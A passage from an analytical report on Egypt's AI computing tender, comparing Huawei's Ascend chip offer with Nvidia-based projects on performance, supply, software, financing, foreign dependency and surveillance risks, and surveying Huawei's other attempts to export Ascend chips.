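The projects could still affect the tender. If government agencies can rent Nvidia chips inside Egypt, they have less need to own a cluster, and the communications ministry could no longer want everything Huawei offered. The effect would be weaker for the army and the police. They may insist on hardware they control, and American licence conditions might prevent them from using Nvidia's chips anyway. Egypt could therefore have both a commercial cloud and a Huawei system for the security services, which would suit a government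 that likes to deal with both the United States and China.

Lee's mid-September article is the last available report on the tender itself. In November, Williams mentioned only reported competition between Chinese and American companies for data-centre contracts. Egypt may still be comparing offers, may have shelved the project, or may have chosen a supplier without announcing it, as governments often do when the customer is the military. The first seems most likely, since three months is not long for a large public contract.

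### "The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington"

That was Alhurra's headline on 13 September, and Lee's article makes the clearest argument that the United States came out ahead. Lee pointed out that Xi left with general promises to expand cooperation, while the $1 billion project announced soon afterwards would use American technology. She saw the same pattern across the region, where she wrote that Chinese involvement "is broader than it is deep". Chinese companies have signed dozens of technology agreements there, but the largest computing projects have gone to American suppliers. Alhurra is US-funded and has some interest in this conclusion, but the contrast holds in Egypt, where the biggest AI data centre the country has announced is to run on Nvidia's chips and no comparable Chinese contract followed Xi's visit.

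The headline, however, overstates the evidence. Washington did not win a contract in Egypt. The partners in the deal are Egyptian, African and British-controlled companies, and there is no sign that the State Department arranged or financed it. Nvidia will sell chips to the venture in undisclosed quantities, and the early orders could be small if the first $200 million goes mostly on buildings and power equipment. The American government's strongest control over the project is the export licence, which it would have had without responding to Huawei.

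Lee's reading also treats the two projects as rivals, but they were not competing for the same contract, so Huawei could not have lost to the other venture. The events of September do suggest that private investors in Egypt preferred Nvidia when they were free to choose. The Egyptian state's own choice, for systems its security agencies might use, was still not public in December.

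## How capable are the chips, and can Huawei deliver them?

The 2,008 Ascend chips in Huawei's offer could do about as much training work as 300 to 450 of Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip from 2025. Huawei makes several hundred times as many Ascend chips a year as the offer includes, so it has the capacity to fill the order. But it can't meet demand in China, and in September 2026 Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said Chinese customers came first.

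### The chips on paper

Chip speeds can be compared only at the same number format. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise. Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and often run the finished models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The speeds below are in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations a second.

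| Chip | Release | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | about 0.4 | not native | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | about 0.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | about 0.8 | not native | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | not published | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
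| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 2.25 | about 4.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

Xu (2025) announced the 950DT's figures in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C's memory figures. TrendForce (2025) put the 910C's speed at about 0.8 PFLOPS and reported that the chip joins two 910Bs in one package, so the speeds and bandwidths for the 910B are half of the 910C's.

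The 950DT does less arithmetic than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Epoch AI rates the 950DT at 0.5 of an H100 and the 910C at about 0.8. Huawei gave the new chip much smaller processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), probably because small dies are easier to make. But the 950DT handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers directly, reads its memory faster and has links two and a half times as fast.

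Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a 950DT can read them at most 40 times a second, so one user gets at most 40 tokens a second. Operators make this profitable by serving many users with each read. A single 910B doesn't have enough memory to hold that model, and two together would read it about 32 times a second.

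The 950 series also includes the 950PR, a cheaper version with the same processor dies but only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. The Next Web reported that Huawei was offering Egypt the 950DT, which is the sensible choice for a training cloud. Buyers might not get the full 144 GB of memory, though. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB.

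At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as a Huawei 950-series chip. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to its next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### What 2,008 chips amount to

A fair conversion has to include the share of the rated speed that each maker's chips achieve in practice:

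Equivalent Nvidia chips = (number of Ascend chips × speed of each × share achieved) ÷ (speed of one Nvidia chip × share achieved)

A well-run Nvidia cluster might achieve 40% of its theoretical peak computing performance in training. A reasonable estimate for Ascend is 30%. Huawei's Pangu team reported that figure in May 2025 after training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. A less experienced customer would probably do worse.

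If all 2,008 chips are from the 950 series, the order is worth about 335 B300s. At 1 PFLOPS per chip and 30% utilization, the chips supply about 602 PFLOPS of useful 8-bit arithmetic, while one B300 supplies 1.8 PFLOPS (4.5 at 40% utilization). By the same method, but using 16-bit speeds, 600 of the older 910Bs are worth 80 B300s. They supply 72 PFLOPS (600 × 0.4 × 0.30), and one B300 supplies 0.9.

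| Ascend chips | H100s, on paper | H100s, at 30% against 40% | B300s, on paper | B300s, at 30% against 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,008 of the 950 series | 1,015 | 761 | 446 | 335 |
| 600 of the 910B | 243 | 182 | 107 | 80 |
| 1,408 of the 950 series and 600 of the 910B | 954 | 716 | 420 | 315 |

Bloomberg's figure of a "few hundred" of the most powerful Nvidia chips is therefore about right if it refers to the B300. It would be too high for Rubin, since the order would match only about a hundred of those. Choosing between the 950DT and the 910B for the inference clusters makes little difference to the total. The choice would matter more to users, since a 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast as a 910B and holds more than twice as much at full specification.

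Huawei's offer looks better on memory bandwidth. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they could together read about 8,000 terabytes a second, roughly the same as 1,000 B300s. A customer who mainly wants to run trained models would get more from the order than the training comparison suggests.

Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the chips for Egypt would cost about $40 million. Enough B300s to match them in training would cost $13 million to $18 million, and enough to match their memory bandwidth would cost about $40 million. Huawei hasn't published a price, and it might offer a discount to win its first large foreign customer.

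Huawei's bid is much smaller than the American-equipped projects in the region. A B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so the 20 MW first stage of the Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy site could run about 10,000 of them. In November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 chips of that class for each of two Gulf companies. On paper, the site's first stage would be about 22 times as large as Huawei's offer, and each full Gulf allocation about 78 times as large.

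### Why Huawei links so many chips together

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Xu said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei would seek its advantage in designing whole systems. It calls these systems SuperPoDs, which are groups of chips on a network fast enough for software to treat them as one machine.

The first SuperPoD, launched in March 2025, connects up to 384 of Huawei's 910C chips. Together they deliver about 300 PFLOPS, compared with about 180 at the same precision for Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack. A SuperPoD due in the last quarter of 2026 will connect up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and occupy 1,000 square metres.

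According to Epoch AI, a GPU's connection drops from 900 gigabytes a second inside an Nvidia rack to 100 outside it, so Nvidia's software is designed to keep the heaviest traffic inside. Huawei uses optical links to extend fast connections across many cabinets. This suits models made up of many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small.

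The largest SuperPoDs can't let every chip send data to any other at full speed at the same time, as the 384-chip system does. To connect 8,192 chips, Huawei links 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. The advertised link speed only measures how fast a chip can put data into the network, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published figures showing how fast the data gets across. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area but doubts that they make up for its weaker chips.

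Egypt's order would be a small system by these standards. The 1,408 chips for training would fill exactly 22 racks of 64, which suggests Huawei planned them as part of a SuperPoD. The company also sells time on a similar cluster. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes a system of 1,024 linked chips that delivers up to 1,000 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision and is scheduled to open to customers outside China on 30 November.

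Huawei's 384-chip system uses a lot of electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Huawei's system therefore uses nearly four times the power for about 1.7 times the arithmetic, or 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

The optical links account for some of the difference. Huawei says it replaced 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 new ones in an upcoming SuperPoD of 4,096 chips, saving more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That saving works out to about 134 watts per chip.

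Xu gave no power figures for the 950DT. If it uses about as much power as the 910C, Egypt's order would draw about 3 MW, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 MW for the equivalent B300s. Running all the time, the Huawei machines would use roughly 20 gigawatt-hours more a year.

### CANN and CUDA

Good software can matter more than the choice of chip. It divides a model among the chips, schedules their communication and keeps the right data close to the processor. Epoch AI cites a test by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one set of serving software and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. Nvidia's CUDA has had years of such tuning by the world's leading AI developers, much more than CANN, which Huawei released in 2018.

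In the best-known failure, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If one of China's best AI companies couldn't do this with Huawei's engineers on site, an Egyptian ministry has reason to worry about the training part of the offer.

Other attempts to train models on Ascend have gone better. Huawei's own researchers have trained a very large model, Pangu, on the chips. iFlytek, Huawei's partner in the Egyptian bid, has used them to train its Spark language models, and in January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend hardware. All three companies had strong reasons to persist, since Ascend is Huawei's own product, iFlytek is a close partner, and Zhipu, like Huawei, is on the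 US government's Entity List.

Serving a finished model is easier than training one. Xu said Huawei's cloud served DeepSeek's R1 model to a fast-growing number of users early in 2025, and that its engineers worked until the end of April to make the 910B and 910C keep up. The two inference clusters offered to Egypt therefore carry less technical risk than the training cloud.

Huawei is trying to reduce the gap. It promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and later announced that it had done so and that CANN worked with PyTorch, vLLM and other widely used open-source tools (Huawei, 2026). The 950 series also has hardware for CUDA's style of programming, in which many small threads apply the same instruction to different data. Earlier Ascend chips could only apply an instruction to a whole block of numbers, which made it hard to move code written for Nvidia chips to them.

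Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, told reporters in September 2026 that frontier laboratories cared far less about CUDA than they had two years before. He said they now wrote much of their code in newer languages, whose compilers could translate it for different chips. Liao has a commercial interest in saying this, but the trend he describes is real.

Chinese developers' choices suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed. The Next Web noted in August 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, were still running on Nvidia hardware. A month later, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. This is partly because Chinese companies find it increasingly difficult to get Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek would be unlikely to order so many after the R2 failure unless it expected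 them to work.

### Chipmaking tools, yields and memory

Huawei designs its chips but depends on other companies to make them, mainly SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. American and allied export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC will fit about 224 million into the same area on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

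Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of smaller chips because AI dies are so large. If defects are scattered randomly across a wafer, the share of good dies, or yield, falls exponentially as die area increases. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, the yield would be only 18% for a die the size of those in the 910C (about 665 square millimetres) and 35% for one the size of those in the 950 series (about 400 square millimetres). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many good dies from each wafer. Real yields may be higher because designers can switch off faulty parts of a die, but the calculation shows why Huawei accepted a smaller processor.

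For now, the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States lead the HBM market. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the turn of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC, and on smuggling.

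Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 has four parts:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory
- 430,000 of the 910C, using stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 of the 950DT, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, using smuggled HBM

The total is nearly double the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, and it agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Even at the top of the uncertainty range, Huawei's output would provide only about 6% as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its share would stay at around 1% until 2028.

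The figures for the 950DT, the chip Egypt would need most, are the least certain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the source. CXMT may be supplying Huawei quietly. If it isn't, Huawei may have made far fewer than 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, or found more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumed.

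Even if Huawei's supply for the year were only the 80,000 chips built with smuggled memory, the 1,408 for Egypt's training cloud would be less than 2% of it. A chip shortage alone therefore can't prevent a sale of this size, but it does affect how many such sales Huawei can make and which customers have to wait.

### Chinese customers come first

At the September session with Liao, Xu said Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad because it couldn't yet meet demand at home, according to a transcript in ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) ("Eric Xu: Huawei's Ascend has passed Nvidia in China"). He said the company gives priority to Chinese customers with urgent needs. Outside China, it supplies a very limited number of customers that either can't get an alternative or want a second option.

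Egypt could qualify as a customer that wants a second option, and its political value to Beijing might persuade Huawei to supply its 2,008 chips before filling a Chinese order. But Huawei would find it harder to do the same for a dozen countries, or to supply an Egyptian expansion ten times as large. Xu expected supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and later in China.

Xu also said that a few countries, which he didn't name, had a strong need for the 950 SuperPoD, and that Huawei was testing it with them and supplying small quantities. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, published a slightly different version in which the tests and deliveries had already taken place. If he meant hardware located abroad, Huawei may already have made its first Ascend exports without publicity, though nothing suggests that Egypt was among the buyers.

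Domestic competition for these chips is intense. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. Liao expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion weights within two years, on clusters of around 200,000 chips each. Huawei's rivals also need the same scarce memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 65% by 2028. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers led by the two companies were likely to take a much larger share of the country's AI server market.

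### Was the 950DT shipping by late 2026?

Huawei was installing 950DTs by the autumn of 2026, but probably not yet in large numbers. At its September conference, the company said 950-series SuperPoDs had entered commercial use. The same day, Xu told reporters that those built on the 950DT were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. Huawei may have been referring to systems built on the 950PR, which had been on sale since early 2026, or to a few early installations.

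Two clusters had opened by November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) ("Huawei presents first 'export' AI cluster based on Ascend 950DT accelerators"), which drew on reporting by the South China Morning Post. Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom launched one in September with room for 1,024 chips. The other opened in mid-November in the southern port of Shantou and cost about $150 million.

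The Shantou cluster in China serves customers abroad without sending them any chips. It stands beside a landing station for undersea cables, which carry their requests in and the answers back out. Huawei can sell computing this way to countries that would never receive enough hardware for a data centre. This arrangement wouldn't suit the Egyptian tender, because few governments would send police or military data to another country for processing.

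Huawei's 12-month schedule would give it some time to produce the chips. If Egypt awarded the contract in early 2027, Huawei might not need to install them until later that year, when 950DT production should be well under way. By then the 950DT would no longer be Huawei's best chip. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is due to launch in the first quarter of 2027, and the 960 series is to have twice the computing power of the 950 series. Large Chinese customers will want the new model, which could make it easier for Huawei to spare 950DTs for Egypt.

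## Why would Egypt consider Huawei, and what would each choice cost it?

Nvidia's chips would probably give Egypt more computing for its money than Huawei's, at least for training models. But Huawei has worked in Egypt for about 25 years and was willing to supply systems for the police and the army, and Chinese banks might finance the purchase. If Egypt chose Huawei, it would depend on the company's software and risk American penalties. American chips would leave it dependent on export licences that Washington can withdraw.

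### What Egypt wants the computing for

The second edition of the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers 2025 to 2030, includes computing infrastructure as one of its six pillars. The government wants 30,000 AI specialists, more than 250 AI companies and 6,000 AI research publications a year, twice the current number. It also wants a "national foundational model", a large model that Egyptian developers could adapt to many uses. The first strategy, from 2021, concentrated on education, agriculture, health and water. The second extends AI to the courts, transport, energy, tourism and urban planning, according to *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026) by AFTE, an Egyptian group that campaigns for free expression.

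Egypt's most quoted target is for the information and communications technology sector to contribute 7.7% of GDP by 2030. The government took the figure from a PwC paper on AI's economic impact in the Middle East, so it is closer to a consultant's forecast than a costed plan. As evidence that computing power raises GDP, the government cites a white paper from Inspur, a Chinese server company, which found that countries with more computing power are richer. But rich countries can afford more computers, so this doesn't show that a data centre would make Egypt richer.

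Huawei's 1,408 training chips could train a national model with 100 billion weights on a trillion tokens in a little over 16 days. Training would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, and the chips would supply about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming 1 PFLOPS each and 30% utilization. The result wouldn't compete with the best models, but it could be a useful Arabic one.

Egypt could also rent the computing. The same job would take about 210,000 hours on one H100. At $3 an hour, roughly what cloud companies charged in 2025, that would cost about $630,000. Buying 1,408 of Huawei's chips would cost about $28 million at the price Epoch AI assumes. Egypt has already obtained the computing for one national language model, Karnak, which it launched in February 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Buying a cluster makes sense if Egypt can keep it in use for years, or if officials refuse to put data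 such as police and military records on anyone else's machines.

Egypt has also been encouraging private data centres. In June 2026 the telecoms regulator licensed an initial $400 million project by Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and Data Center Solutions. It was the tenth data-centre licence in two years (Quenum, 2026, *Egypt Bets on Data Centers and AI to Drive Digital Economy Growth*). A licence doesn't mean a data centre will have AI chips, since many store files and run websites without them. The same month, Moawad (2026) reported in *Egypt Targets AI and Cloud Investment with National Data Centre Strategy* that several ministries were preparing a national plan for data centres and cloud computing on Sisi's orders. TheCUBE Research puts planned investment at $500 million to $860 million a year from the 2026–27 fiscal year.

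The government hopes to make Egypt a regional hub. Submarine cables between Europe, Asia and Africa cross the country, which Adeli considers one of its main advantages in the digital economy. The cables are less of an advantage for AI. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal can go from Egypt to Marseille, about 3,000 kilometres by cable, and back in about 30 milliseconds. A chatbot often takes several seconds to answer, so few users would notice whether its chips were in Egypt or France. Cheap, reliable electricity matters more to an operator, and Egypt had rolling blackouts in 2023 and 2024. The cables are also largely irrelevant to a data centre for the Egyptian police, whose users are nearly all in Egypt.

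### Huawei's 25 years in Egypt

Huawei started in Egypt with telecoms equipment and later moved into 5G and cloud services. By 2009 it had a training centre in Cairo, and theCUBE Research says Huawei has trained 10,000 developers in the country. In 2024 it opened a cloud region in Cairo, which also serves customers elsewhere in Africa, and announced an Arabic language model at the launch. That September, China and Egypt announced five technology agreements. According to Alhurra, the plans covered worker training, a larger local operation for Huawei, research in chip design, an open-source Arabic model and a technology investment fund of up to $300 million.

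iAfrica reported that Huawei promoted its networking, computing and electrical power equipment together at its data-centre summit in Egypt in spring 2026. A ministry that has never built an AI data centre may well prefer one supplier for all three to an American consortium that may not have been formed yet.

The 2024 agreements promised Egypt skills as well as equipment. *Woven Networks* (El Kadi, 2025), a London School of Economics doctoral thesis on Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE in Egypt and Algeria, found that similar promises had produced little in the past. Drawing on 107 interviews and an original dataset, it found that the two companies helped to expand internet access and increasingly put local people in senior jobs, where they picked up management skills. But Huawei and ZTE did little to build the technical abilities or productivity of local firms. Like their Western competitors,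 they also made it harder for those firms to win a larger share of their own market.

The governments' priorities were part of the problem. El Kadi found that officials in both countries seemed to care more about getting modern equipment quickly and efficiently than about long-term learning. Huawei's 12-month schedule would suit officials with those priorities. El Kadi did at least some of the fieldwork during the pandemic, well before this tender, and Egypt may have bargained harder since. The agreements on training and chip design suggest that it has, but the test will be whether Egyptian engineers can run a cluster without Huawei's help.

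### Debt, dollars and yuan

TheCUBE Research thinks money will decide the tender. Egypt has more than $165 billion of external debt, and its loan programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was due to end in December 2026. The Suez Canal, one of Egypt's main sources of dollars, now brings in about $4.67 billion a year. It has lost over 60% of its revenue because of the wars in Gaza and Iran, according to *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Hamzawy, 2026). TheCUBE Research concludes that an American bid priced in dollars can't compete unless it comes with cheap loans.

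Chinese state banks have often lent money to Huawei's customers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than $30 billion of such credit lines, according to theCUBE Research, and analysts said this credit let Huawei undercut its rivals by about 30%. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, considers China much more willing than the United States to offer Cairo large investments, construction and advanced technology.

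Egypt could also pay Huawei through its currency-swap line with China, which theCUBE Research says has doubled. Egypt's central bank would exchange Egyptian pounds for yuan with China's central bank, then lend the yuan to an importer to pay Huawei. The two banks would later reverse the exchange, with interest, so the swap is a loan that Egypt must repay in yuan. Those yuan would be hard to get because Egypt buys far more from China than it sells there.

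But the order is too small for any of this to be decisive. The 2,008 chips might cost about $40 million. Buildings and power equipment for 3 MW might add $30 million, and networking and iFlytek's software could bring the total to around $100 million. Even now, the Suez Canal earns that much in about eight days. The total is also at most a fifth of what Egypt reportedly plans to invest in data centres each year.

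Financing would matter much more for a larger system. Equipping a 200 MW site would cost over $5 billion, and Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) describes Egypt's megaprojects as increasingly dependent on outside financial support. A bank that paid for Huawei's first centre might also finance its expansion. But Egypt could rent computing on Nvidia chips from the privately financed Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy venture, without the government spending its dollars on the chips.

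Nobody has reported a price or loan terms for Huawei's offer. Azzam told Alhurra that Huawei's processors were a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's and might be easier to obtain. They are probably cheaper per chip, but B300s with the same total training power would cost less than half as much. Cheap credit could offset that difference if Egypt already wanted a Chinese system, but it is a poor reason to choose one.

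### What each supplier could hold over Egypt

Both choices would make Egypt dependent on foreigners, in somewhat different ways.

| | Huawei and iFlytek | An American consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Software | CANN, which few engineers outside China know | Mainly CUDA, if the chips are Nvidia's |
| Exposure to US rules | Possible penalties for using certain Ascend chips | A licence that Washington can refuse or withdraw |
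| Foreign access to data | Chinese intelligence law | US CLOUD Act, if an American company runs the cloud |
| Conditions on use | None reported | Possible, but not known |

Azzam warned that leaving Huawei later could mean investing heavily and rebuilding some systems, but said Western suppliers posed the same risk. The problem would probably be worse with Huawei, because Egypt would have fewer engineers to hire and few foreign customers to learn from. The applications could be harder to replace than the chips. TheCUBE Research points out that an organisation can move its customer records to a new system, while errors in a civil registry are much harder to fix. Models such as Karnak are easier to move.

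American penalties are a less predictable risk. Azzam said that tighter US restrictions could interrupt deliveries of chips or software updates even after the centre had opened. A commentary in the state-owned China Daily conceded that closer ties with sanctioned Chinese companies could bring "secondary sanctions" (penalties for dealing with a sanctioned company) on Middle Eastern governments. Huawei's place on the Entity List doesn't by itself trigger such penalties, but Washington could pressure Cairo in other ways. Egypt receives $1.3 billion a year in US military aid, according to L'Orient Today's *Sissi walks a diplomatic tightrope as he welcomes Xi in Cairo*. In 2019 American officials threatened Egypt with sanctions over an order for Russian Su-35 fighter jets, and the jets never arrived.

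Washington seems very unlikely to go that far over 2,008 chips. It would more likely make Nvidia licences harder to get. According to theCUBE Research, the Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei hardware and accepted conditions on staff as it sought American chips. If Washington asked the same of Egypt, a small Huawei cluster could put much larger Nvidia projects at risk.

Buying from American companies has its own risks. Chips already installed would keep working if Washington withdrew a licence, but Egypt might lose access to replacements and support. The CLOUD Act also lets American authorities order US companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. This would matter much more if Microsoft ran the Egyptian cloud than if Egyptians ran it on Nvidia or AMD chips, since the chipmakers wouldn't hold the data. Chinese law can oblige Huawei to assist China's intelligence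 services, but Huawei's access to the data would similarly depend on whether its staff ran the centre or could reach it remotely.

Putting the servers in Egypt wouldn't guarantee local control of the software, encryption keys or updates, Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra. Anyone who controls these can use the keys to read the data and the updates to change what the system does. TheCUBE Research recommends that Egypt insist on its own operators, with full administrative access, whichever supplier it chooses.

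TheCUBE Research also argues that the main advantage of an American system is that Egypt could reverse its decision. It says American conditions are set out in licences, which a buyer can negotiate or challenge, while demands from Chinese intelligence would stay secret. The transparency point is fair, but Washington can also reverse its own decisions.

### Surveillance and the data protection law

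Egypt passed a personal data protection law in 2020, but enforcement was not due to begin until around November 2026. In September, theCUBE Research reported that the centre meant to supervise it was not yet operating. Even when enforced, the law would do little to limit the population-database searches that Huawei and iFlytek offered. Article 3 exempts national security bodies, which the law defines to include the interior ministry. That ministry runs the police and the civil registry, so the exemption could cover both the database and the officers searching it.

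The government presents its AI policy as protective of citizens. In his foreword to the strategy, Sisi promised an approach that "safeguards individual rights" and strong rules for handling data. The government also listed ethical and responsible use as its first objective, and its charter for responsible AI makes humans answerable for final decisions. However, the government has not said publicly what the searches would be for.

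AFTE criticised the strategy in July, before the bid became public. It objected to plans to use AI to gauge public opinion and assist the courts, and warned that "smart and secure services" could become tools for surveillance. It argued that citizens would be more exposed to the state and have fewer ways to seek redress. AFTE wants specific legal duties that people can enforce instead of general references to human rights. It also found that officials had consulted companies, technical experts and government bodies, but not parliament or civil society.

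AFTE also complained that the government had issued guidelines for generative AI in March 2026 but none for neural networks. The distinction is muddled, because generative models are neural networks. However, rules written for chatbots may not apply to face recognition, which uses neural networks to identify people without generating text or images.

Another concern is that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept messages and track political opponents, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by theCUBE Research. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's leaders were directly involved. A rights group would read this as a warning, but a security service might see such help as a reason to choose Huawei.

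American chips wouldn't prevent any of this by themselves, because similar recognition software runs on Nvidia hardware. Protection would have to come from conditions in the export licence or from Egyptian law, which exempts the likely users.

### Egypt's policy of not choosing

Egypt has good reasons to avoid committing to either power. It was the Soviet Union's main ally in the Middle East in the 1950s and 1960s, and Hamzawy argues that it does not want the same role with China. He expects Cairo to diversify its partnerships, including military and technology ones, "without binding itself to a patron superpower". Beijing isn't asking for exclusivity either, since it has partnerships with Iran, Turkey and the Gulf states and stable relations with Israel. A few days before Xi arrived, Chinese fighter jets trained in Egypt alongside the Egyptian air force's Western-made jets.

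The Belfer Center describes Egypt's approach as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", though it adds that Cairo still gives priority to Washington. Ahmed Aboudouh of Chatham House, a British research institute, told L'Orient Today that Egypt was "hedging, like everyone else in the region".

Hedging between American and Chinese suppliers is harder in computing than in diplomacy. Egypt would need engineers for two kinds of software, and it couldn't easily move work from one system to the other if a supplier cut it off. It already bears a similar expense by flying American, French and Russian aircraft in its air force. For AI, the extra cost would be tolerable if the two systems did separate jobs, but much harder to justify if Egypt mixed both makes of chip in one government cloud.

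The policy also gives Cairo a reason to wait. Huawei's bid attracted Washington's interest, which Egypt can use to seek better terms, such as cheap loans or fewer conditions on use, but only while it might still buy from Huawei. Once it signs with either side, it loses most of that leverage. Waiting also has few drawbacks for now, because Egypt can rent computing power in the meantime and both suppliers are about to release better chips.

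## Where else has Huawei tried to sell Ascend chips?

Huawei has been trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad since at least spring 2025. By early December 2026, no buyer seems to have publicly confirmed a delivery, though a small private shipment would be easy to miss. Malaysia came closest. Its government announced an Ascend-based national AI system in 2025, disowned it within days, and returned to Huawei's chips in 2026 without announcing a decision. Foreign customers can now rent Ascend chips through Huawei's cloud, which is easier for most of them than importing the chips.

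| Date | Possible buyer or host | Chip | Quantity | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Skyvast, a Malaysian company | Ascend, model unknown | 3,000 by the end of 2026 | Unresolved in July 2025 |
| July 2025 | United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 910B | low thousands | No interest |
| July 2025 | Saudi Arabia | 910B | low thousands | Talks, no known deal |
| July 2025 | Thailand | 910B | low thousands | Unclear |
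| June 2026 | Latin America | Ascend, model unknown | unknown | Under consideration at Huawei |
| September 2026 | Malaysian government | 910C | unknown | No supplier announced |

### The offers of July 2025

Huawei offered the 910B, already an older chip, to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. On paper, 3,000 of these chips would do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 1,200 of Nvidia's H100s. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025), the two Gulf states had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years. Huawei was therefore offering them weaker chips, and less than 1% as many as they expected from American companies.

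The Jerusalem Post reported that parties in the UAE showed no interest in the chips. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia* identifies one of them as the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

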